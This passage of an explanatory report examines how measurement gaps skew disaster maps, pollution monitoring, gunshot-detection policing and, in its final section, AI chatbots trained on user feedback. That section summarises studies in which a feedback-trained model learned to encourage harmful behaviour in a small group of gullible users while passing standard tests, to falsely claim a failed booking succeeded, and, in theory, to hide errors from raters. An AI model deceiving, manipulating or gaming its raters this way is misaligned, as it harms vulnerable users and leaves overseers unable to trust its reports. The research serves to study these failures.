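Vulnerable people posted less on Staten Island, but that may not be true of every disaster. Zou and colleagues studied rescue requests during a hurricane in Houston and found higher rates in poorer neighbourhoods. Samuels, who measured something different, concluded that the same hurricane silenced vulnerable residents.

| | Zou and colleagues | Samuels |
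|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Rescue requests on Twitter | All location-tagged tweets, minus some from automated accounts |
| Divided by | Households | Residents |
| Size of each area | Census block groups of 600 to 3,000 people | Hexagons of 5 square kilometres |
| Areas compared | 374 of 3,333 block groups, each with at least one request | 213 hexagons with damaged buildings and some tweets before the storm |
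| Main result | Higher request rates where incomes and employment were lower | Fewer tweets per person where more residents were vulnerable |

A neighbourhood can have a high rate of requests even if people in need there are unlikely to post. Suppose that 10% of households in one neighbourhood need rescue and 5% of those post a request, so the request rate is 0.5%. In another neighbourhood, 2% need rescue and 20% of those post, so the rate is 0.4%. The first neighbourhood has the higher request rate even though each household in need there is a quarter as likely to post. Something like this could have happened in Houston, because neighbourhoods with high request rates were on lower ground and had more rain.

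The correlations also leave out the 2,959 block groups that had no requests. Some of these stayed dry, but others may have flooded without anyone posting a request. Of the 374 that remain, 251 had exactly one request, so their rates depend only on how many households they contain. One request is 0.33% of 300 households but 0.1% of 1,000. If poorer block groups tend to be smaller, this alone would create part of the pattern. It probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the correlations were stronger among the 64 block groups with at least three requests. The study also found almost no link with the Hispanic share of residents, but this is weak evidence because the search was limited to English tweets.

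Samuels used 13 measures of vulnerability, including poverty, unemployment and disability. Together they explained 9.7% of the variation in tweets per person on normal days and 41% on 27 August, when the flooding was worst. Most of the measures were associated with fewer tweets that day. An analyst who corrected for each area's usual Twitter activity would therefore miss much of the shortfall in tweets from vulnerable areas, because it appeared only during the crisis.

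However, total tweets are a poor measure of calls for help. A resident with a dying phone might stop chatting and tweet only a plea for rescue, which would lower the area's total while adding a request. Samuels suggests that power and network failures caused the silence but didn't measure who lost service. Evacuation is a less likely explanation than in most hurricanes, because officials had told Houston residents to stay at home.

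Comparing flood reports with flood damage comes closer to showing whose flooding goes unreported. Esparza and colleagues did this for Tropical Storm Imelda around Houston in 2019 and Hurricane Ida in New York in 2021. They used reports from the driving app Waze and 311 calls, which the earlier evidence on complaint lines gives reason to distrust. Both sources had gaps in areas with more minority residents and single-parent households. But the damage figures came from claims to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which people also have to file, so a household that contacted nobody would appear in neither the flood reports nor the damage figures.

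Together, these studies give fairly good reason to expect weaker coverage in vulnerable areas. The Harvey rescue requests show that people in such areas do sometimes post on Twitter, but they don't show that Twitter captured as much of the need there as elsewhere.

### Did the gaps send help to the wrong places?

Responders in Haiti used the map to decide how, when and where to direct resources, according to a 2010 report for the United States Institute of Peace. Corbane and colleagues say that it directly supported search and rescue teams. In Houston, volunteers read posts by hand to find people who needed rescue. Zou and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of 195 people who had asked for rescue on Twitter found it very or extremely useful, but the survey couldn't include people who had no way to post.

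Evidence that quiet neighbourhoods got less help because of the map is much harder to find. Researchers would need records of where rescue teams went, and would have to compare equally damaged neighbourhoods that sent many messages with those that sent few. Ushahidi's Jon Gosier, replying to Ball and colleagues, wrote that he knew of no case in which responders had relied only on crowdsourced data for critical decisions. Gosier had an interest in defending the platform, but if he was right, responders could have sent crews to Saint Antoine based on other information.

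Samuels predicts that vulnerable areas could receive fewer resources because they produce less data. Research on Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, summarised by Esparza and colleagues, comes closer to showing real harm. A year after the storm, many low-income participants were still in temporary housing, while middle-class users of social media had recovered better. But the middle-class users also had more money, which would have helped them whether or not they posted anything.

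### Giving some posts more weight

An analyst who knows that posts are unevenly spread can count some more heavily than others. Dhakal (2025), in *Mitigation of Spatial Bias in Social Media Data for Disaster Relief*, tried this with location-tagged tweets from New York City during Sandy. The method compares the places people tweeted from with the city as a whole on building density, elevation, distance to the shore and a satellite index of surface water. Roughly, if 10% of the city lies close to the shore but only 4% of tweets come from there, each of those tweets should count 2.5 times. An algorithm searches for weights that improve the match on all four features at once.

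The overall similarity score rose from 0.679 to 0.895, and the score for surface water rose from 0.605 to 0.948. The algorithm set the weights to raise these scores, so the increases mainly show that it worked. The weighted map also closely agreed with FEMA's official map of the flooding, which is more encouraging.

Even so, the weights depend on elevation and distance to the shore, and low ground near the shore is likely to flood. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the terrain rather than the tweets, just as a map of buildings accounted for most of the agreement in Haiti. A fair test would check whether the weighted tweets predict flooding better than terrain alone. Like other kinds of reweighting, the method also can't supply data for a neighbourhood where nobody tweeted.

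A drop in social media posts can be a sign of damage. Samuels cites earlier work on Hurricane Harvey in which falls in Twitter activity correlated with damage as strongly in some areas as rises did in others. A map could therefore flag sudden drops as well as bursts of posts, but only where people had tweeted regularly before the storm.

### Damage seen from above

Satellite images can show damage to the homes of people who have no way to send a message. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft platform on which an analyst labels a few damaged and intact buildings in an image and a small AI model classifies the rest. The platform and its predecessors have supported the response to 31 disasters since early 2023.

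Crisis maps miss different people for different reasons. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings in the Black River area and 17,000 of 61,000 in Montego Bay. The team marked these as unknown so that responders wouldn't mistake a hidden building for an intact one. Damage under an intact roof doesn't show. The platform also reports results for buildings on an existing map, which may be years old, so newer homes can be missing. The estimated totals for Black River and Montego Bay covered only buildings larger than 50 square metres, which leaves out the smallest homes.

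In Montego Bay, the model found an estimated 86% of damaged buildings, and 71% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. After Cyclone Gezani struck Madagascar in February 2026, the equivalent figures were 97% and 79%. In both cases people checked the model's results against the imagery without visiting the buildings, so the figures measure agreement with a human reader. The survey in Haiti showed how often human readers can be wrong, though they had the harder task of grading damage rather than just detecting it.

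Robinson and colleagues report ground checks from disasters in 2023. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, field data showed that the model had found 80% of damaged buildings and that 86% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. The results were worse for health facilities after that year's earthquakes in Turkey. An independent evaluation found that the map correctly identified 94% of undamaged facilities but only 43% of damaged ones, partly because it didn't count rubble that had fallen outside a building's outline. An aid agency that assumed every unflagged facility was intact would have missed more than half of the damaged ones.

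Researchers usually judge damage maps by a single overall score. In *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) call this practice theoretically fragile and propose using several scores instead. How each score varies across the city would also matter to people in a thinly observed district. A model that finds 86% of a city's damaged buildings might find 95% in the districts that contain four fifths of them and only 50% in the rest.

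## Does effort move to where the sensors are?

Researchers can also use satellites to see what organisations do when their official sensors aren't recording. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that rewarding measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work. Researchers can't test this with official records alone, because those cover only the measured work, so they need a second measure that nobody has a reason to improve. They have found one for American air monitors that run only on certain days, Chinese air monitors that cover only certain places, and microphones in Chicago that pick up only gunfire.

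### Cleaner air on monitored days

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether each county meets national limits on particle pollution. If a county fails, its factories face stricter permits, and the area can lose federal highway money. Many monitors trap particles on a filter that a technician has to collect, so the EPA saves money by letting some sites run only one day in three or one day in six. For more than twenty years, it published the sampling dates in advance.

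The economist Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air around 1,193 one-in-six-day sites on all six days. The satellite passes at about 10:30 each morning and measures particles in the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide. That is much cruder than a monitor on the ground, but it works the same way whether or not the monitor is running. The basic comparison is

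$$\log(\text{particles}) = \beta \times \text{off} + \text{controls},$$

where "off" is 1 on an unmonitored day and 0 on a monitored one. The estimate of β was 0.016, which means about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. Air quality differs by about as much between weekdays and weekends. Weather and business don't follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule itself is the likely cause.

Zou checked this by looking for the pollution gap between scheduled monitoring days and other days in places where nobody had a reason to work around the calendar. The gap did not appear near sites that ran every day, or near more than 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the six-day schedule but have no legal limit to enforce. When a site that ran every sixth day closed permanently, the gap around it disappeared, although the calendar still listed the days it would have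 run.

After the monitors closed, pollution rose on the former monitoring days and stayed about the same on the others. The gap had therefore come from somebody cutting pollution on monitored days without shifting it to the days in between. People near a monitor got slightly cleaner air one day in six, and their air on the other five days was probably no worse than it would have been without one.

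Residents could still lose out if the monitor's record made their county look cleaner than it was. If the air is dirtier by a fraction $g$ on each of the five unmonitored days, the true average is $1 + 5g/6$ times the monitor's average. A gap of 1.6% therefore raises the true average only about 1.3% above the monitor's. But the gap exceeded 7% after months in which a county's fine-particle level had passed the annual limit, then 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a county with a monitor average of 14.5 would have a true average of about 15.3 and would escape controls that it should face.

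Factories would find it hard to coordinate such cuts, and they rarely have last month's monitor readings. Local governments have the readings, and they can issue air quality warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 warnings and found that they were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The monitoring calendar influenced only about 100 of them, which is too few to explain the pollution gap but suggests that some local officials knew the calendar and acted on it. Industry may also have contributed to the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product makers, which often run below capacity and can choose when to produce.

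### A second study with different answers

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) returned to the question with newer data, covering fine particles at 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution averaged about 4% higher when daily sites were offline and 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline. This seems to confirm the earlier study, but the details don't match.

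| | Zou | EPA Office of Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution measure | Satellite readings | A model that combines satellites, weather and ground monitors |
| Daily sites | No gap on the six-day calendar | 4% higher when offline |
| One-in-three-day sites | Gap under 0.3%, not significant | 9% higher when offline |
| One-in-six-day sites | 1.6% higher when off | Inconclusive |

Daily sites have no scheduled days off and go offline for maintenance or because of a fault, so a gap there needs a different explanation. A local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects dirty air, but wildfire smoke could also raise pollution and interrupt a monitor at the same time, and the inspector general's analysis didn't exclude wildfires. When the inspector general's office tested each of 609 daily sites separately, 22 had significantly dirtier air while offline and 24 had significantly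 dirtier air while online. These results show little sign that agencies generally switch monitors off on bad days. An earlier analysis by the EPA's air quality staff also found no such pattern across the network, although 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites lost more data on high-pollution days.

The evidence for intermittent sites is stronger. Of 423 sites, 151 had significantly dirtier air while offline and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. But the pollution estimates came from a model that uses readings from ground monitors, so the estimates may be less reliable on the days when those monitors are off. The national comparison also didn't adjust for weather, season or location, and the EPA Office of Inspector General acknowledges that its simple method may make its estimates less accurate. Zou's smaller figure has better support because it comes from a more independent measure and held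 up under more checks.

The office wrote that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site" and show only a risk of under-reported pollution. But it described one suspicious case, in which Texas gave a company near-live readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news report, the company used the readings to adjust its emissions and lower the pollution the monitor detected.

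Small differences in pollution can matter when a site is close to the limit. Of the 173 sites where the air was dirtier while the monitor was offline, 31 would go from meeting the 2024 limit for fine particles to exceeding it if the EPA accounted for the difference. Residents near those sites may be missing pollution controls that the law would otherwise require.

The office recommended that the EPA share the monitoring schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and that it regularly screen sites against other pollution measures. The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not show to the office, didn't support the findings, but it agreed to both recommendations. It stopped posting the schedule in December 2024 and promised a screening tool for fine particles by 30 January 2026.

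Restricting access to the monitoring schedule may achieve little, because local agencies still receive it and Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments. Anyone who learns one date in a six-day cycle can work out the rest. Continuous automatic monitors would leave no unmonitored days to exploit, and they now cost about $22,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for filter monitors. The share of fine-particle sites with an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

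### Cleaner air near Chinese monitors

Continuous monitoring covers every day, but a monitor still measures the air in only one place. China's central government judges each city's progress on pollution by averaging the readings from its monitoring stations. Between 2012 and 2014 it automated those stations in three waves, so that local officials could no longer easily alter the data. Officials could still improve their city's average by cleaning the air around the stations.

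Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, tested this with satellite estimates of fine particles from 2008 to 2017, which cover places with and without monitors. They compared the change in pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor with the change farther away:

$$(\text{near}_{\text{after}} - \text{near}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{far}_{\text{after}} - \text{far}_{\text{before}}).$$

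Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected a whole city, such as a windy year or a recession. Cities automated in three waves, so if a national policy had cleaned up the areas near monitors in 2012, the researchers could have seen the same improvement in cities that hadn't yet automated. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends near monitors and farther away.

After automation, pollution near monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. The effect on whole cities was small and not statistically significant.

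A relative fall of 3.2% could mean that pollution dropped near the monitors, that it rose elsewhere, or both. The small citywide effect doesn't show which happened. The national network has about four stations per city, and a circle with a radius of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the areas near monitors total little more than 110 square kilometres. A Chinese city's administrative area includes the surrounding countryside and typically covers thousands. Cleaning up such a small part of it would barely change the average even if no pollution moved. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary for policymakers by the same researchers, adds that the improvement shrank steadily with distance and faded out beyond about 120 kilometres. This suggests that cities cleaned unevenly more than it suggests that they moved pollution from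 one place to another.

The summary also reports that heat-detecting satellites recorded a 10.1% fall in the probability of industrial activity near monitors, relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near monitors rose, which is consistent with spraying water to bring particles down. Official documents in 72 cities openly listed measures for the areas around monitors, such as limits on traffic and coal. The response was stronger where city leaders had better prospects of promotion.

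Monitors are more common in developed, urban areas, so the researchers infer that richer city residents benefited more from the cleaner air than people in the countryside. They didn't measure the health of either group.

### Doing business with the monitor's operator

Officials still manipulated readings after monitoring was automated. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the stations' samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore took the stations away from city governments and hired six private firms to run them. It divided the cities into twelve lots, gave each firm two, and paid the firms itself.

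Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that after the reform, cities started giving other work to the firms that ran their monitors. They studied city-firm pairs that did business together at some point between 2015 and 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to its chance with the other five firms. The average chance across all pairs was 12.5% before the reform. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

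After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measures did not change. Fisman and colleagues avoided datasets that combine satellite data with ground readings, like the inspector general's, because false ground readings could affect them. They estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform.

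The researchers didn't observe anyone altering a reading, and the cities that signed contracts were already more polluted. The satellite measure follows ground readings only loosely, so it could miss a small real improvement. Still, the timing is hard to explain if the operators were neutral.

Enforcement also changed once a city had a contract with its operator. Penalties for air pollution fell among firms within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to firms 30 to 45 kilometres away, while penalties for water and noise pollution showed no such change. In the study of automation, officials had cleaned the air near monitors to lower the readings. If a friendly operator could lower the readings instead, officials had less reason to police the factories nearby. Effort can therefore move away from a sensor when there is an easier way to change its readings.

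### Gunshots and emergency calls in Chicago

A new sensor can also draw effort away from problems that people report themselves. ShotSpotter, a system sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire, and police go to the location even if nobody has called. Residents of American cities report only about 12% of gunfire, according to an estimate from Washington and Oakland, so the microphones can alert police to much more of it.

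Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used logs of calls to 911, the US emergency number, to compare how response times changed in districts with and without the microphones. The system's alert records only cover responses to gunfire, while the 911 logs also include people who needed an officer for other reasons. As in China, the staggered installation dates helped separate the effect of the sensors from citywide trends.

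For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer after the system arrived. Officers took 13% longer to reach the scene, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. In the 2024 draft by Topper and Ferrazares, which put the dispatch delay at 23%, dispatchers had needed an average of five minutes to find an officer for the most urgent calls, and they now took about a minute longer. About 3 in 100 of these calls lead to an arrest, so a 9% fall means roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls.

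The delay appears to come from a shortage of officers. The system produced about 70 alerts a day across the city, and police gave each one the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls. Answering them took about 75 hours of officers' time a day. On days when a district had relatively few officers on duty, the dispatch delay was 27%, compared with 14% when it had more. Each additional alert in a district added about six seconds to the average dispatch time that day.

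Chicago also opened new police data centres in many of the same districts, an average of 73 days apart from the ShotSpotter launch. These could have slowed the police too, but adjusting for them made little difference. The arrival times are less certain than the dispatch times because officers failed to record about 45% of arrivals.

The people who waited longer lived in the districts with sensors. Neighbouring districts without sensors showed no delay, which makes sense because dispatchers rarely send officers across district lines. Chicago's sensors therefore shifted police attention within the same districts, from residents who had phoned for help to sounds that microphones had picked up. They didn't pull police out of unmonitored districts. Comparing total police activity by district could have missed this, since a district can receive just as much police time while its callers wait longer.

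### What happened when the microphones went off

If the alerts caused the delay, response times should have improved when the system shut down. Chicago ended its contract in September 2024. In May 2026, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. After the shutdown, police answered urgent calls unrelated to gunshots 4.2 minutes faster in patrol areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement in other areas.

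The project's director, the sociologist Robert Vargas, told a city council committee that the study was not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*. SoundThinking's chief executive objects more strongly in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. He points out that the study compared spring and summer with autumn and winter, when there is less crime, and that about two minutes of the improvement happened in places that never had sensors, which leaves about 2.2 minutes that the shutdown could explain.

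Both points are fair, and the company's monthly breakdown raises a further doubt about timing. Response times in the former sensor areas were already level with those elsewhere in July and August, before the shutdown, and didn't pull clearly ahead until December.

The company also predicted that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect. The project's website compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Response times improved by 2.36 minutes in former sensor areas and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference of about 1.3 minutes is similar to the delay of nearly two minutes in officers' arrival that Topper and Ferrazares measured after the launch. However, violent crime also fell by 11.3% in the former sensor areas, which could have freed officers even without the shutdown. The removal data therefore add only modest support to the earlier study.

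The company also objects to the decision to leave out gunshot calls. Leaving them out is reasonable when asking whether other callers got help sooner, but it would be a mistake when judging the system as a whole. Average response times don't include shootings that neither a caller nor a microphone reports, just as they don't include unreported potholes. Turning off the sensors may have helped people who called and also hidden victims for whom nobody called.

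### What the sensors found

ShotSpotter brings police to gunfire that they would otherwise miss. In a year-long trial in Durham, North Carolina, it more than doubled gunshot notifications, and the median police response time fell by 1.2 minutes, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*. But of 52 serious incidents, the system detected 26 and residents reported 50, so most of the extra notifications were probably for less serious gunfire.

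The Manhattan Institute's *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* concludes that ShotSpotter helps police recover shell casings and guns, but that departments should expect to answer many alerts for each one that produces evidence of a shooting. A study of Chicago and Kansas City led by the criminologist Eric Piza found better response times and more evidence. According to Northeastern University's *What Does the Science Say About ShotSpotter*, the promised increase in arrests and convictions and drop in gun violence did not follow. Topper and Ferrazares also found no significant change in gun arrests or the number of gun victims in Chicago.

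The sensors might still help victims survive. In the University of Chicago Crime Lab's op-ed *Researchers* (2024), analysts compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the system. The fatality rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, and the overall rate was 17%. Across the 2,124 shootings in sensor areas in 2023, that difference would mean about 85 lives saved. SoundThinking reports that the analysts put the chance that the system saves lives on this scale at about three in four, which is well short of the certainty researchers usually require.

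Any such gain has to be weighed against the delays for other emergencies. According to the 2024 draft, police took 69 seconds longer to reach calls for medical help after the system arrived. Ambulance crews in Chicago wait for police when a scene may be dangerous, so some patients may have received treatment later. Topper and Ferrazares didn't measure how many of those patients died, and the Crime Lab's estimate counts only people who had been shot.

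## Do AI models trained on user feedback fail the people whose harm leaves no signal?

The Chicago residents who waited longer for police had at least phoned for help. Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may close the window without complaining, or may leave satisfied and discover the mistake weeks later. Training a chatbot on users' reactions can fail a person through *neglect* or *exploitation*. Neglect occurs when her bad experience leaves no signal, so training does nothing to improve the model's responses to her. In exploitation, she gives a misleading signal, such as a thumbs-up for harmful advice, and training makes the model give her more advice like that.

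### How a reaction becomes a reward

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting text. Developers then usually adjust them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, gives each answer a score $r$, and developers train it so that

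$$P(\text{annotator prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

matches the annotators' choices as closely as possible. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, which makes the score a proxy objective.

Users' reactions are free to collect, but few users react. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's AI assistant on the "Love" heart, which users attach to about 0.1% of replies. They labelled a million replies, using 1 for those with a heart and 0 for those without, and trained a reward model to predict the label.

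Under this scheme, silence counts as a 0 whatever the reason, so a contented user who never presses hearts looks the same in the data as a user who came to harm. Suppose one group sends 10% of all messages but, when equally pleased, reacts a fifth as often as everyone else. That group supplies only about 2% of the hearts. The reward model can learn that hearts are rare in the group's conversations, but it has few examples of which replies help. Han and colleagues also observed that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bond with the AI, so hearts carry less information about other requests.

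Annotators can fill some of these gaps, because the developer chooses which conversations they judge. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its engineers sample conversations so that the mix of regions and languages matches either real traffic or a set target, and no single character accounts for more than 3% of the sample. But an annotator who reads a transcript can't see what happened to the user afterwards.

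### A chatbot that learned to harm 2% of its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on exploitation. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO, a method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and doesn't need comparisons between pairs of answers. After each round, they collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again, until the ratings stopped improving.

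In one of four settings, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they felt drawn to something harmful, such as drug use, violence or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful replies. The background text implied that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the text didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

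Being rare did not protect the gameable users, because a model that can tell users apart gives each one the answer they reward without losing ratings from the rest. If the model had to treat everyone alike, encouraging drug use would gain it ratings from 2 users in 100 and lose it ratings from the other 98.

The same arithmetic explains why average scores looked good. If 2% of users are gameable and a model harms all of them but nobody else, 98% of its conversations are still fine. On standard tests for toxic language and for flattery and agreement with users, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. The tests probably didn't contain the cues that triggered its harmful replies.

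Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Screening often helped, but no version they tried worked reliably. In a setting where the ticket-booking tool always failed, unscreened training taught the chatbot to claim that it had booked the ticket. With screening, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

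The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm. It can't show how often this happens, because no real person took part and the researchers wrote the differences between users into the text. They argue that the simulated users needn't be typical, since a small minority who react this way would be enough to produce the harm. That is a fair reply, although a real minority would probably give fainter cues and less consistent ratings. Harmful behaviour also emerged when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

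### Training on real users' reactions

The experiments at Meta involved real users and produced milder problems. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant in a live test, each on at least a million messages. The version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more of them, and a moderate version received 9.7% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and when the researchers pushed the training too far, it began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

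The 28% is an average across users, so it can't show whether some were worse off. A person who asks for something dangerous and gets it might leave a heart, which would count as an improvement.

Nie and colleagues later concluded that reward models built from users' reactions were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the reward model scored long answers above questions. They also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was likely to flatter them. In one release, the reward model scored the new chatbot higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell. Meta now uses predicted reactions only to help choose examples for training.

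This removes one route to exploitation, but Meta's target for these chatbots is still engagement, and a user who depends too heavily on a chatbot raises engagement, at least for a while.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater can also reward the wrong behaviour because she doesn't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the rater forms a belief about what she didn't see. Let $J$ be the average true value of the system's behaviour by her own standards, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value she assigns given what she saw. Ordinary RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$.

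Suppose an assistant tries to install software, and half of its attempts succeed. The rater sees only a log. A success is worth 10 to her, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. If the assistant hides the error message, the failure is worth −4, because she doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave the log blank. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a blank log means a hidden failure, so she values it at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

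| What the assistant does | True value ($J$) | Value to the rater ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 4 | 4 |
| Installs and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overrates what happened, counting cases where she doesn't as zero. A system shows deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than those of the truly best system. Here $E^+$ rises from 0 to 1.5. If the rater thought a blank log was more than 50% likely to hide a failure, showing errors would look better to her and the problem would disappear.

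Too much suspicion of blank logs causes a different problem. Suppose now that successful installations leave the log blank by default, while failures always show an error. The assistant can instead print a long report of each success, but reading it is tedious, which lowers the success's value from 10 to 8. The default has a true value of 4 and the long report 3. Skipping the job also leaves a blank log, and a rater who thinks such a log has only a 20% chance of being a success values it at 2. To her, the default looks worth 0, the long report 3 and skipping the job 2, so RLHF teaches the assistant to write long reports. This is *overjustification*: the average amount by which the rater underrates what happened, $E^-$, is lower than under the default, which is truly best, but so is the true value $J$. If she put the chance above 30%, skipping the job would look best.

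Their main theorem says that, if what happens fully determines what the rater sees, at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on a system that looks best to the rater but isn't, and the truly best system doesn't look best to her. The proof rests on a short identity:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

Training picks a system with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so the left side is larger. The right side must then be larger too, so either $E^+$ has gone up, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ has gone down, which is overjustification.

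The theory is about events that a rater doesn't see, and extending it to people nobody hears from requires more assumptions. Lang and colleagues assume a single rater with fixed values. For the theory to extend, she would have to care about the missing people's welfare and treat their silence as a better sign than it is. The system would also have to be able to harm them without changing anything she sees. A manager who reads a summary of complaints could fit this description.

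An explanation based on evaluators' false beliefs fits thumbs-up ratings poorly, because each user rates only her own conversation. If a harmed user never rates anything, her experience is missing from the score even if nobody believes anything false about her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about attributes missing from a proxy describes her situation better.

### Languages with little data

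Developers may neglect speakers of languages with little text online because they have fewer examples, annotators and tests in those languages. *LSR* (2026), a paper on West African languages, cites a finding that RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data but by only 20% in languages with little. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little data, even when users had no hostile intent.

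The gap has shrunk since then, though it persists in some models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 requests in English and to 35 of the 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but software did the translating and judging. The highest rate, 24% for one type of request in Yoruba, is based on six answers judged unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

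Leading models may not have this gap in every language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) found that a range of leading and Korean-tuned models produced less harmful content in Korean than in English. But Korean has far more online text than Yoruba, so the result may not hold for the languages with the least data.

Safety tests are scarce in those languages as well. As of March 2026, according to *LSR*, no published evaluation had systematically examined safety in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo, even though people in Nigeria, Ghana and neighbouring countries were already using AI systems for health and legal matters. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 21 safety resources for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages.

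Accuracy follows a similar pattern. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested how well text survives translation through a chain of languages and back. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, averaged 91.0 on chains of languages with plenty of data and 89.9 on those with a moderate amount. Its average fell to 75.4 on African and South American languages, where the next-best model scored only 43.7. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that the best model solved 79.4% of riddles overall, but even the strongest models struggled with riddles from the hardest communities. Some of that difference may come from the riddles themselves.

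AI models don't always give worse answers in languages other than English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. The English advantage ranged from −0.2 to 2.5 percentage points and was not significant across the four models. The data are consistent with a moderate gap, of up to about 6 points, only for Grok 4.

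These studies show who gets worse service more clearly than why. A model trained on little Yoruba will write poor Yoruba whether or not Yoruba speakers rate its answers. The 45% and 20% figures come closest to isolating the effect of feedback, because they measure what RLHF changed. But a model that understands a language poorly may also learn less from the same feedback.

### Users with weaker English or less schooling

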